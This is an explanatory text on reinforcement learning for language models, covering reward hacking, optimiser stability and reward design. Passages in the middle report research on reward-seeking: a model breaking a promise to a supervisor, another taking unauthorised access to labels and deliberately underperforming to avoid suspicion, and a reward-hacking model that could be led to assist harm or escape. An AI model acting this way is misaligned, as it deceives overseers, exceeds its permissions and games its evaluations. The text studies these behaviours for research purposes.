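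reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

where the constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the methods (this β is not the strength of a KL penalty). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the gold score is 1. Reaching that point takes about 150 samples per question. With about 22,000 samples, d is 3 and the gold score is down to 0.75.

Best-of-n has no training loop that could get stuck, and raising n only makes the search for a high proxy score more thorough. If the gold score falls as n grows, premature convergence cannot be the reason.

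Better proxies delayed the damage in language models. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, summarise this result as a curve whose slope becomes less pronounced with larger reward models and more training data. They then tested how common the pattern is elsewhere, using small artificial worlds such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. For each world, they drew pairs of random rewards and blended them to make proxies at varying distances from the true reward. They controlled the optimisation pressure by changing the weight on entropy in the objective, and used value iteration to compute the best policy almost exactly.

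The true reward dropped at some point in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases as pressure on the proxy increased. This figure includes any drop, however small, and random rewards in toy worlds are a poor guide to how often large models hack. But since value iteration left almost no room for search errors, the experiments confirm that a fault in the reward is enough to cause the drop.

### Why the true reward turns down

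Karwowski and colleagues explain the turn geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward is a direction in the space of frequencies. The possible policies fill a solid with flat faces in that space. Optimisation moves in the direction of the proxy until it hits a face, then slides along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy.

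In a two-dimensional example of the turn, c is the amount of useful work that the proxy counts and u is the amount it misses. The proxy is c and the true reward is c + u, so their gradients are 45 degrees apart. A policy starts at c = 2 and u = 2.5, and can raise c without lowering u until it reaches a boundary at c = 4.5. Along that boundary, each extra unit of c lowers u by five units, until u reaches zero at c = 5.

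| Stage | Proxy (c) | Missed work (u) | True reward (c + u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| At the boundary | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| End | 5 | 0 | 5 |

In the interior, raising the proxy also raised the true reward, because their directions were less than 90 degrees apart. The boundary forced a turn of about 79 degrees away from the proxy's direction, and moving along the new path lowered the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues proved that each successive turn takes such a path further from the proxy's direction, so each unit of movement gains less proxy reward than before. The danger therefore grows with optimisation pressure and shrinks when the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction.

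They used this geometry to derive an early-stopping method that provably avoids the drop. The reasoning needs only a bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the unknown true reward. If training moves at an angle φ to the proxy, its angle to the true reward is at most φ + θ. The true reward must be rising while that sum is below 90°, so training should stop once φ reaches 90° − θ. In the example, θ is 45°, so training stops at the boundary, with a true reward of 7.

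The guarantee means that training sometimes stops when continuing would have raised the true reward. For example, a true reward of c − u also lies 45 degrees from the proxy, and under that reward the last stage would have brought a gain of 3. The rule still stops training before that stage, because the guarantee has to hold for every true reward within the bound. Someone must also supply θ, and designers of a language model's reward rarely know the angle between that reward and what they want. If their estimate is too low, training can continue after the true reward starts to fall.

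Early stopping amounts to deliberately weaker search, which makes sense only when the fault lies in the reward. For a policy stuck on a shortcut that scores 0.6, it would make the shortcut permanent. (Some researchers instead restrict the size of the gradient to discourage hacking, a method that belongs with the discussion of steepness.)

### Models that learn to follow the grader

In Gao's experiments, a policy drifted towards whatever a particular reward model overrated. A sufficiently capable model can learn the more general strategy of working out what the grader will reward and doing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this reward-seeking, and devised a test for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

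The difficulty is that a reward-seeking model and a model that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. Telling the model in a prompt that the grader wants something else doesn't settle the matter, because models often recognise such statements as a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model had learned about its grader. They trained one copy on invented articles and papers in which the grader rewards one behaviour while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. A second copy received documents with the roles reversed. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), defines the measure as

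grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader rewards it and the other authority opposes it) − (rate when the roles are reversed)

Documents about any behaviour can make it more common just by drawing attention to it. Using two copies and subtracting one rate from the other removes much of that effect.

They applied the test to several stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the job.

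| Stage of training | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents about a grader that rewards completion barely changed how often the late version broke promises. Most of the gap between the copies came from the other one, which became much more honest after learning that the grader rewards honesty. A plausible explanation is that the late version already acted as though graders reward finishing the task.

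The trend was similar for harmless coding habits. Højmark and colleagues tested three, including whether the model wrote loops in a compact or a long form, and averaged the results over 14 evaluations. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little, so it wasn't just becoming more obedient to authority.

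As a check, they tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. On one coding habit, its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A hacking version of another model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can also occur separately. A model may add a command that skips difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about graders, and a reward-seeking model may do honest work because it expects that to score well.

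In the two-score comparison, reward-seeking scores the same as following the developers' intentions wherever the grader is right, and higher wherever the grader is wrong in a way the model can predict. Better search therefore gives no reason to expect reward hacking to go away. Højmark and colleagues note that developers usually deal with a bad proxy by adding training examples where it differs from the intended goal, but that a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on those examples too.

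### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), written with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

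A basic version of such a pressure follows from the natural policy gradient. If a fraction q of rollouts show a trait, then with small steps q changes at a rate proportional to

q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀)

where R₁ is the average reward of rollouts with the trait and R₀ the average without it. If 10 per cent of rollouts contain reasoning about the grader, and they average 0.7 against 0.6 for the rest, the rate is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. The trait need not cause the higher reward. It spreads just as well if it merely tends to appear in rollouts that succeed for some other reason.

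Variety in the training environments matters because it divides the training time among narrow tricks. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates. In a single environment, a trick specific to that environment and a general habit of working out what the grader rewards can each benefit from all 1,000. If the updates are spread evenly over 100 environments, each trick can benefit from only ten, while the general habit can still benefit from all 1,000. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training allows reward-seeking reasoning to dominate by the end, even if it is very rare at the start.

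Starting probability and reward therefore both matter, as they did for the three answers. Redwood Research's "behavioral selection model", which it compares to Bayesian updating, similarly separates how strongly training selects a pattern of thought from how likely the pattern was beforehand. Højmark and colleagues measured an increase that fits the prediction about variety, but they followed one training run and did not vary its range of tasks, so their measurements cannot show that variety caused the increase.

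### A hack that avoided a perfect score

Højmark and colleagues also cite a hacking case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports the company's tests of the model. A model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for its task, then submitted a deliberately worsened solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Accessing the labels is itself a problem with the reward, as is copying from an answer key. Better search would not prevent it, but blocking access to the labels or scoring detected theft at zero could.

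Giving up part of the score can be consistent with maximising it if the model took into account that its solution might be inspected. Suppose a solution with a perfect score has a 50 per cent chance of passing inspection, and one with a score of 0.95 has a 90 per cent chance. The expected scores are 0.5 and about 0.86, so the worsened solution is the better choice. The quoted reason fits that calculation, though a single transcript can't show whether training had rewarded such caution.

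If a task is impossible, honest work earns nothing and any successful cheat scores higher, so a more thorough search makes cheating more likely. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, attention turned to automatically graded tasks, many of which seemed to be malformed or impossible.

In August 2026, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effect of such tasks by training a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. According to Astral Codex Ten, the resulting "Hacker Opus" cheated on many graded tasks but was no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests that involved no hacking, benchmarks or grading. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape to the open internet. However, the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would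 be graded and placing a clearly visible grader in its environment.

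## How does a steep objective make training unstable, and what steadies it?

Training typically becomes unstable because the optimiser's steps are too long for the curvature of the loss, so whether a loss is too steep depends on the step size. Reward hacking is a separate problem, and a policy can hack its reward while its training curves stay smooth.

### The threshold on a quadratic

Close to a minimum at x*, the loss for a single parameter x is roughly ½λ(x − x*)², where λ is the sharpness. Its slope is λ(x − x*), so one update of gradient descent gives

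new x − x* = (x − x*) − ηλ(x − x*) = (1 − ηλ)(x − x*)

Each update multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be positive and below 2/η. With η = 0.1, the limit is 20.

| Sharpness λ | Factor per update | Size of an error of 1 after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.5 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.12 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 6.7 |

All three runs overshoot the minimum at every update, but a rise in sharpness from 19 to 21 is enough to turn a shrinking swing into a growing one. (If the optimiser acts on an out-of-date gradient, the limit is lower still.)

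With many parameters, the error on a quadratic splits into separate directions, each with its own curvature and its own factor by which every update multiplies the error. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues give an example with curvatures of 20 and 1 in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). At a step size of 0.09 the factors are −0.8 and 0.91, so both errors shrink. At 0.11 they are −1.2 and 0.89, so the error grows in the steep direction while still shrinking in the flat one. The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, and so how fast the others can converge. If the curvatures were 2,000 and 1, the step size would have to stay below 0.001, and an error in the flat direction would take about 700 updates to halve.

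### The edge of stability

A neural network's loss is not quadratic, so its sharpness changes as the parameters move. Cohen and colleagues tracked the sharpness of image classifiers during training, mostly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They computed each gradient from all the training examples, which removed sampling noise. While the sharpness was below 2/η, it tended to rise, a pattern they call progressive sharpening. In one network, trained with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

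Another run used a step size of 0.01, which set the limit at 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to swing along the steepest direction, as the quadratic predicts. Such swings grow slowly at first. At a sharpness of 202, each update multiplies a swing by −1.02, so it takes 35 updates to double in size. The loss spiked only after about 215 updates, then fell again. After that, the loss rose and fell over short periods but kept falling over long ones, while the sharpness hovered at or just above the limit. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it across a wide range of networks and step sizes.

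They also showed that the step size limits the sharpness. They trained a network at η = 2/200 until its sharpness levelled off near 200, then cut the step size to 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and levelled off near 300.

An engineer could avoid the edge by choosing a step size so small that the sharpness never reaches the limit. In one comparison, training this way took 3,700 updates, while training with a larger step size took 1,000. Cohen and colleagues judged step sizes this small to be completely unreasonable for standard networks on CIFAR-10.

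### Why the swings stop growing

On a true quadratic, a run that crosses the limit diverges. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why a neural network usually doesn't. Large swings along the steepest direction push the parameters towards regions of lower curvature, whereas a quadratic has the same curvature everywhere. This push comes from the third-order term of the loss and grows with the square of the swing's size, so it is negligible for small swings.

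Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. In simplified form, each update gives

new x = −(1 + ηy)·x

new y = y + η(α − βx²/2)

where α measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness and β how strongly the swings lower it. With η = 0.1, α = 1 and β = 200, a run that starts at the limit of 20 with a displacement of 0.01 develops as follows.

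| Update | Sharpness | Size of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0.01 |
| 12 | 21.2 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 22.1 | 0.12 |
| 31 | 19.5 | 0.31 |
| 37 | 17.0 | 0.07 |

At first the swings are too small to stop the sharpness from rising. Once their size passes √(2α/β), here 0.1, they lower the sharpness faster than descent raises it. The sharpness drops below 20, the swings die down, and progressive sharpening begins again. Damian and colleagues compare the equations to those for predators and prey, because excess sharpness makes the swings grow and the larger swings then reduce the sharpness. They show that, averaged over these cycles, gradient descent behaves as though it were minimising the loss with the sharpness constrained to be at most 2/η.

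Their analysis assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time, and it takes progressive sharpening as given. *Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (Li, Wang and Li, 2022) partly explains why sharpness rises and why it falls. In the experiments, sharpness rose and fell with the size of the weights in the network's last layer, which amplify the effect of every earlier weight. For a squared error, descent changes the squared size of those weights in proportion to −(f − y)f, where f is the network's prediction and y is the correct label. If the label is 1 and the prediction is 0.4, this expression is +0.24, so the weights grow and the loss gets sharper. If a swing pushes the prediction to 2.5, it is −3.75, and the weights shrink quickly. The correlation had occasional exceptions, and Li and colleagues describe parts of their argument as heuristic.

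Training can also diverge before the correction takes effect. Li and colleagues cite a proof that this happens in a very simple network, with two linear layers and one training example, if the sharpness exceeds 4/η.

### When sharpness rises

Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, examined what happens before a run reaches the limit. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and step sizes from one ten-millionth up to the point of collapse, for 200,000 updates each. The optimisers differed in how they used momentum, which combines the current gradient with earlier ones. In a common form of momentum with a setting of 0.9, past gradients add up, so steps on a steady slope become ten times as long as they would be without momentum. Lee and Lee therefore compared runs by effective step size, which includes this multiplier.

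On that scale, the curves for different optimisers almost coincided until they neared the edge. With very small steps, the sharpness ended lower than it started and the loss barely fell. With larger steps, the sharpness dipped and then rose while the loss fell quickly. With even larger steps, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the step size, as the 2/η rule predicts.

The choice of optimiser mainly affected the sharpness limit for stability. Cohen and colleagues had already derived how momentum changes this limit on a quadratic. With momentum of 0.9 and η = 0.01, the limit is 380 for classic momentum and about 136 for Nesterov's variant. In Lee and Lee's runs, the two methods followed nearly the same sharpness curve but left it at different points.

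Progressive sharpening does not always occur. Lee and Lee saw it only when the step size allowed the sharpness to settle above its starting value. With a large enough step size, the sharpness settled below that value. A four-layer convolutional network and a small vision transformer showed the same three regimes, though their curves had different shapes. All the experiments used small image models and large batches, and none used an Adam-type optimiser, which is standard for language models.

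### The edge in language models

Adam and its variant AdamW rescale each parameter's step, so the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after this rescaling. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit as

(2/η − γ) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

where γ is the strength of weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) and β₁ is the momentum setting. With β₁ = 0.9, the last factor is 19. At η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the limit is just under 38,000, and weight decay accounts for a difference of only about 2.

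Measuring the sharpness of a large model takes a lot of computation, so Kalra and colleagues instead searched along the direction of the current update for the shortest step that raised the loss. They applied this measure to the published checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters. Its sharpness fell early on and then rose for the rest of training, as the schedule lowered the step size and so raised the limit on sharpness.

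Smaller language models often train at the edge of stability. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. At each checkpoint they froze the curvature and simulated further training on the resulting quadratic with various step sizes. In a typical case, the simulation stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size but diverged at 1.2 times. Real training at that larger step size would have stayed stable, because the curvature can adapt. The pattern was common but disappeared with small batches or after a large enough cut in the step size.

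Cai and colleagues had to correct for another weakness of the fixed quadratic approximation, which predicts runaway growth even where real training is stable. The loss always curved slightly downwards in some directions, and in those directions the factor 1 − ηλ is above 1 for any step size η. With λ = −2 and η = 0.1, for example, it is 1.2.

But language models can also be trained with a step size too far above the stability limit. In runs with a peak step size of 0.04, the estimated limit averaged about a tenth of the step size in use, and those runs ended with a higher loss than runs with moderate step sizes.

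The simple claim that steepness breaks training therefore needs several corrections. The product ηλ matters, not λ alone. Crossing the limit starts an oscillation, which often flattens the loss enough to end itself. And a high measured sharpness may just mean that the step size was small enough to permit it. Steepness is dangerous when it increases faster than this correction can work, or when the step size is far above what the loss can bear. (Scaling up a reward can raise λ as well.)

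The limit also depends on which loss one measures. Kalra and colleagues computed updates for OLMo-2 from mixtures of mathematical text and the model's original training text. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the loss on the original text was about ten times as sharp along the update as the losses on other tasks. A step that improves the model's mathematics can therefore be large enough to raise its loss on the original text. Large steps on such mixtures gave the best scores on a test of school mathematics but lowered scores on a test of general knowledge.

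### Cliffs, exploding gradients and loss spikes

The self-correction takes time, and some losses change too abruptly to allow it. Suppose a program multiplies its input by the same weight w fifty times, as a simple recurrent network does when it reads fifty items. For an input of 1, the output is w⁵⁰, and its slope with respect to w is 50w⁴⁹.

| w | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.29 |
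| 1.0 | 1 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 117 | 5,336 |

The loss gradient contains this slope as a factor, so it can grow more than ten-thousandfold over a small change in w. Engineers call this an exploding gradient, and the place where the loss suddenly becomes steep a cliff. Even with a step size of 0.001, a slope of 5,336 moves w by more than 5 and can undo much of the earlier training. The same can happen in deep networks when many layers each amplify the signal.

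In large models, the usual visible symptom is a loss spike. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, counts a spike as starting when the loss is more than five typical deviations above its recent median, and as ending when the loss has stayed within two deviations of it for three updates. With a median of 2.00 and a typical deviation of 0.01, a loss of 2.06 starts a spike. This kind of detector can miss a loss that rises and stays high, because the median rises too, so *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on preventing spikes, also reports the highest training loss and the final loss on held-out data.

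Many spikes do no lasting harm. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports many that did not affect the training of a 65-billion-parameter model. Others lasted more than 100 updates and were destructive, so the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and bypassed them. Going back discards all the computation done since the checkpoint, and it does not remove the cause if the problem is the step size rather than the data at that point.

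### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping sets a maximum length c for the gradient. If a gradient g is longer, the optimiser multiplies it by c/‖g‖, which shortens it to c without changing its direction. On the cliff above, a maximum of 1 would cut the step from more than 5 to 0.001. (This is not the clipping of probability ratios in PPO and GRPO.)

Clipping limits the length of a plain gradient step but doesn't change the curvature. In the quadratic example with λ = 21 and η = 0.1, clipping the gradient to a maximum size of 1 prevents divergence, since no step can exceed 0.1. The error still doesn't reach zero, and ends up jumping back and forth between about −0.05 and +0.05.

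Clipping biases the average gradient. Suppose nine batches out of ten have a gradient of −1 and the tenth has a gradient of +20. The average is +1.1. Clipping at 1 changes the average to −0.8, so training moves in the wrong direction. Real cases are rarely this extreme, but clipping always reduces the influence of the batches with the longest gradients, which may contain rare examples that the model most needs to learn.

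### Warm-up and decay

Warm-up starts training with a tiny step size and raises it gradually. This keeps η small while the loss may still be very sharp. Raising η from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowers the plain limit of 2/η on sharpness from 20,000 to 2,000, and doing so gradually gives the sharpness time to fall too. Kalra and colleagues found that the sharpness of small language models fell during warm-up and then held steady near the limit.

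A sudden increase in step size is riskier. *Musec* (2026) describes runs in which the loss spiked near update 400 under every optimiser, when the schedule raised the step size by 52 per cent. That increase alone would lower the limit by about a third. The schedule also doubled the batch size and widened the model's attention window then, so the step size may not have been the only cause.

Warm-up slows early progress. OLMo-2's warm-up lasted 2,000 updates. If the step size rises linearly from zero, those updates add up to the same total step size as 1,000 updates at the full step size.

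Learning-rate decay lowers η later in training. This raises the limit on sharpness, damps the swings and lets the parameters settle in steep directions, but the loss may then sharpen until it reaches the new limit. Cai and colleagues found that training sometimes returned to the edge after a moderate cut, but stayed clear of it for the rest of the run after a large one. Decay also slows movement in flat directions, so an early cut can leave useful learning undone. Raising η again later is risky. If a network's sharpness has risen to 290 at η = 2/300, restoring η to 2/200 leaves the sharpness well above the limit.

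### Limits on attention logits

Some instability starts in attention, which language models use to decide how much each token should draw on every other token. Each attention head computes a query for one token and a key for another, and the product of the two is a logit. A softmax turns the logits into attention weights. If two tokens have logits of 1,000 and 990, the first gets practically all the weight, but a 1 per cent fall in its logit makes the split even. With logits of 10 and 9.9, the same percentage fall only moves the split from 52 to 48 to an even one. Large logits therefore make the output very sensitive to small changes in the model's parameters.

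Bai, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, met this problem with Muon, an optimiser that learns more from each token than AdamW does but more often makes the logits explode. In a trial model with 53 billion parameters, the largest logits soon exceeded 1,000, a level that usually brings loss spikes and sometimes divergence. Their remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest logit S of each head after every update. If S exceeds a threshold τ, it multiplies that head's query and key weights by √(τ/S) each. For τ = 100 and S = 400, both sets of weights halve, and the logit falls to 100. (Their model's attention design needs a slightly more complicated rule.)

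Soft-capping instead limits the logit just before the softmax, but the underlying product of queries and keys can still grow. QK-Norm normalises the queries and keys, but Bai and colleagues could not use it because their model never computes its keys in full when it generates text. With QK-Clip and τ = 100, they trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest logits quickly reached 100, stayed there for about 30 per cent of training, and then declined on their own. The trial run had shown what could happen without the limit, but they did not train the full model without it for comparison.

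Other developers have since adopted QK-Clip. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the main difficulty was monitoring the largest logit efficiently, which was solved by reusing maxima that the attention software already computes. In *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on self-driving, QK-Clip with a threshold of 1,000 removed loss spikes. It also made the model more robust to 16-bit arithmetic. The average error was 0.004, compared with 0.032 for QK-Norm.

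A fixed threshold can interfere with heads that work normally with large logits. *MUON-RT* (2026) started from an already trained model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose largest logit was about 4,800. Between 26 and 28 heads had logits above 100 because they direct much of their attention to a few fixed tokens. These logits barely grew in further training, so QK-Clip was unnecessary, and a threshold of 100 would have rescaled heads that were working normally.

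QK-Clip also does not address other sources of instability. In the *Musec* experiments, Muon with QK-Clip was steadier than plain Muon but still oscillated, and at the largest step size it failed to converge on two of three small models. Musec instead clips the momentum's spectrum, which limits how strongly the accumulated gradient can act in any one direction, and it stayed stable as the step size rose. Kimi (2026) attributes the stable training of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, to several changes together, including a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately and an activation function that controls internal signals better.

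### Instability without steepness

Reinforcement learning can also become unstable because one program, built for speed, samples the rollouts and another computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token because they round numbers and order calculations differently. As *FP8-RL* (2026) explains, the trainer then learns from rollouts that its own policy would have produced slightly more or less often, which can destabilise training or make it collapse. The average difference in probability is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found single tokens for which it reached 1.0, meaning that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. A common correction weights each token by the trainer's probability divided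 by the sampler's, with a cap on the weight. If the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the trainer gives it 0.25, the token counts half. Engineers can also reduce the mismatch itself by using a more precise number format in both programs or by making their calculations match exactly. Smaller updates help with only part of the problem. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the gap caused by the sampler using older weights grows with the size of the updates, while the numerical gap stays roughly constant throughout training.

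## Does a more detailed reward make learning better or worse?

A more detailed reward helps when its extra distinctions track progress on the task, because reinforcement learning learns from differences in reward between rollouts. It hurts when those distinctions come from scoring noise or from points available without finishing the task. Both effects can appear in the same training run.

### Three rewards for one task

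Suppose a model has to write a date-reading function that passes ten tests. Rollout A passes all ten. Rollout B doesn't handle leap years and passes eight, and rollout C passes three. Rollout D uses its whole token budget on sensible-looking reading and planning, and submits nothing. The table gives each rollout's reward under three schemes, with its advantage in brackets.

| Rollout | Pass or fail | Share of tests passed | Judge's average score per step |
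|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (+0.75) | 1.0 (+0.475) | 0.7 (0) |
| B | 0 (−0.25) | 0.8 (+0.275) | 0.7 (0) |
| C | 0 (−0.25) | 0.3 (−0.225) | 0.5 (−0.2) |
| D | 0 (−0.25) | 0 (−0.525) | 0.9 (+0.2) |

The pass-or-fail reward reinforces only the correct program. It is hard to exploit without cheating on the tests, but it gives a near miss the same score as an empty submission, and without rollout A it would give no signal. Partial credit ranks all four rollouts and would still rank the other three without A. It also reinforces B, so training may settle on programs that skip leap years. Step scores can show which parts of a long rollout were good, but here they favour the rollout that never finished.

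The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar trade-off. Outcome rewards are simple and scale well when a program can check the answer, but they give little information about individual tokens. Step-level rewards are denser, but the labels are expensive and a policy may learn to write steps that merely look plausible.

### When all the rewards are equal

GRPO weights each rollout's gradient by its advantage. If every rollout in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero, and the group contributes no gradient except from the KL penalty, if there is one.

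With a pass-or-fail reward, the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that one rollout succeeds. This is 99 per cent at p = 0.5, 57 per cent at p = 0.1, and 8 per cent at both p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, so very easy tasks are as uninformative as very hard ones.

Sampling more rollouts makes mixed groups more common, but even the exact gradient can be tiny. In the earlier policy with one logit per answer, the gradient for answer i is pᵢ(rᵢ − J), so the squared length of the whole gradient is the sum of pᵢ²(rᵢ − J)². Since no probability exceeds 1, this is at most the sum of pᵢ(rᵢ − J)², which is the variance of the reward. The gradient's length therefore can't exceed the reward's standard deviation, even when the average reward is poor.

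Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a version of this for language models. For any one input,

length of the gradient ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens, γ measures how strongly the parameters affect the logits, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. If σ falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. Optimisers such as Adam do not rescue these inputs, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, to which such inputs contribute almost nothing.

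Razin's team looked for the problem in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of the datasets, many inputs had a low average reward with almost no spread. In one of these, the task was to describe a table in one sentence, but the untrained model often just continued the text. In another, which consists of questions about stories, the correlation between an input's initial reward spread and the change in its reward was 0.48 under reinforcement learning but only 0.05 under supervised training.

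A larger step size, a different sampling temperature and an entropy bonus were all inadequate. A short phase of supervised training on good outputs worked better, because its gradient does not depend on differences in reward and it leaves the model with more varied scores. On some datasets, supervised training on 1 per cent of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96 per cent of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

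### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two answers correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that accuracy is not enough, because it doesn't measure how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a policy gives a poor answer half the time, a fair one 45 per cent of the time and a good one 5 per cent of the time. An accurate reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. A less accurate one scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, wrongly placing the fair answer above the good one. At the start of training, the less accurate model lowers the poor answer's logit 90 times as fast. With enough training, the policy would learn to give the good answer under the accurate model and the fair one under the less accurate model, but a shorter run may end with better answers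 under the less accurate model.

Razin's team proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. They also proved that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, training on a proxy with more variance sometimes worked better than training on the true reward. The variance also depends on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's likely outputs but similar scores to another's.

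Multiplying the accurate model's scores by 50 would remove its disadvantage in the example. GRPO similarly rescales each task's scores by dividing by the group's standard deviation, but this magnifies errors in the scores by the same factor.

### Three regimes of difficulty

Whether a pass-or-fail reward is too coarse also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, express this as a single ratio,

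ξ = H / E[T]

where H is the number of tokens the model may write and E[T] is the average number it needs to reach its first correct solution. With a budget of 4,000 tokens, the three regimes look like this.

| Average tokens to a solution | ξ | Regime | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.1 | Deficient | Successes are rare, so learning needs a huge number of rollouts |
| 2,500 | 1.6 | Balanced | Successes and failures are both common, and learning is most efficient |
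| 400 | 10 | Ample | Learning is stable, but each round gains less |

In the experiments, learning was most efficient when ξ was between 1.5 and 2.0. Under idealised assumptions, ξ grows steadily as the model improves, so a task that was once the right difficulty becomes too easy.

The theory covers only tasks that the starting model can sometimes solve, and its reward is more detailed than pass or fail because earlier correct solutions earn more. A correct solution at token T earns H − T + 1, where H is the token budget. With a budget of 4,000, a solution at token 1,000 earns 3,001 and one at token 3,500 earns 501. Rollouts can therefore earn different rewards even when all of them succeed. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the ample regime would be less useful than the theory suggests, because most groups would contain only successes and produce no gradient.

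### Noise in fine distinctions

Variance in reward helps only if it reflects differences in quality. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used reward models to score answers to the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". One popular model, Skywork V1, gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, although both had won titles. It gave Jack Sock, a wrong answer, −18.8. Training on these scores would teach a policy to prefer one correct answer to another, and in a group containing only Farah and Sock it would reinforce the wrong answer.

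A reward model can have this fault and still always rank good answers above bad ones. Suppose the true quality of an answer is 0 or 1, and the reward model adds noise of less than 0.5 in either direction. Every good answer still outscores every bad one, but two equally good answers almost never tie. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the noise without losing any real distinction.

Real reward models have no known cut-off points, so Viswanathan's team estimated them. They ran the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off a few of its connections, to see how uncertain each score was. They then grouped answers whose scores were probably equivalent and used each group's rank as the reward. This slowed training by about 15 per cent. With one reward model, the share of equally good answers treated as equal rose from 41 to 79 per cent, but the share of better answers scored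 clearly higher fell from 97 to 83 per cent.

To test the effect on hacking, they trained a reward model on comparisons, four-fifths of which favoured answers that followed instructions and one-fifth hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores at first followed instructions better, then filled its answers with hedges and got worse at the task. Rounding the scores curbed this. With four existing reward models, rounding clearly improved results in 10 of 24 comparisons and made none significantly worse. However, all of these policies started from the same eight-billion-parameter model.

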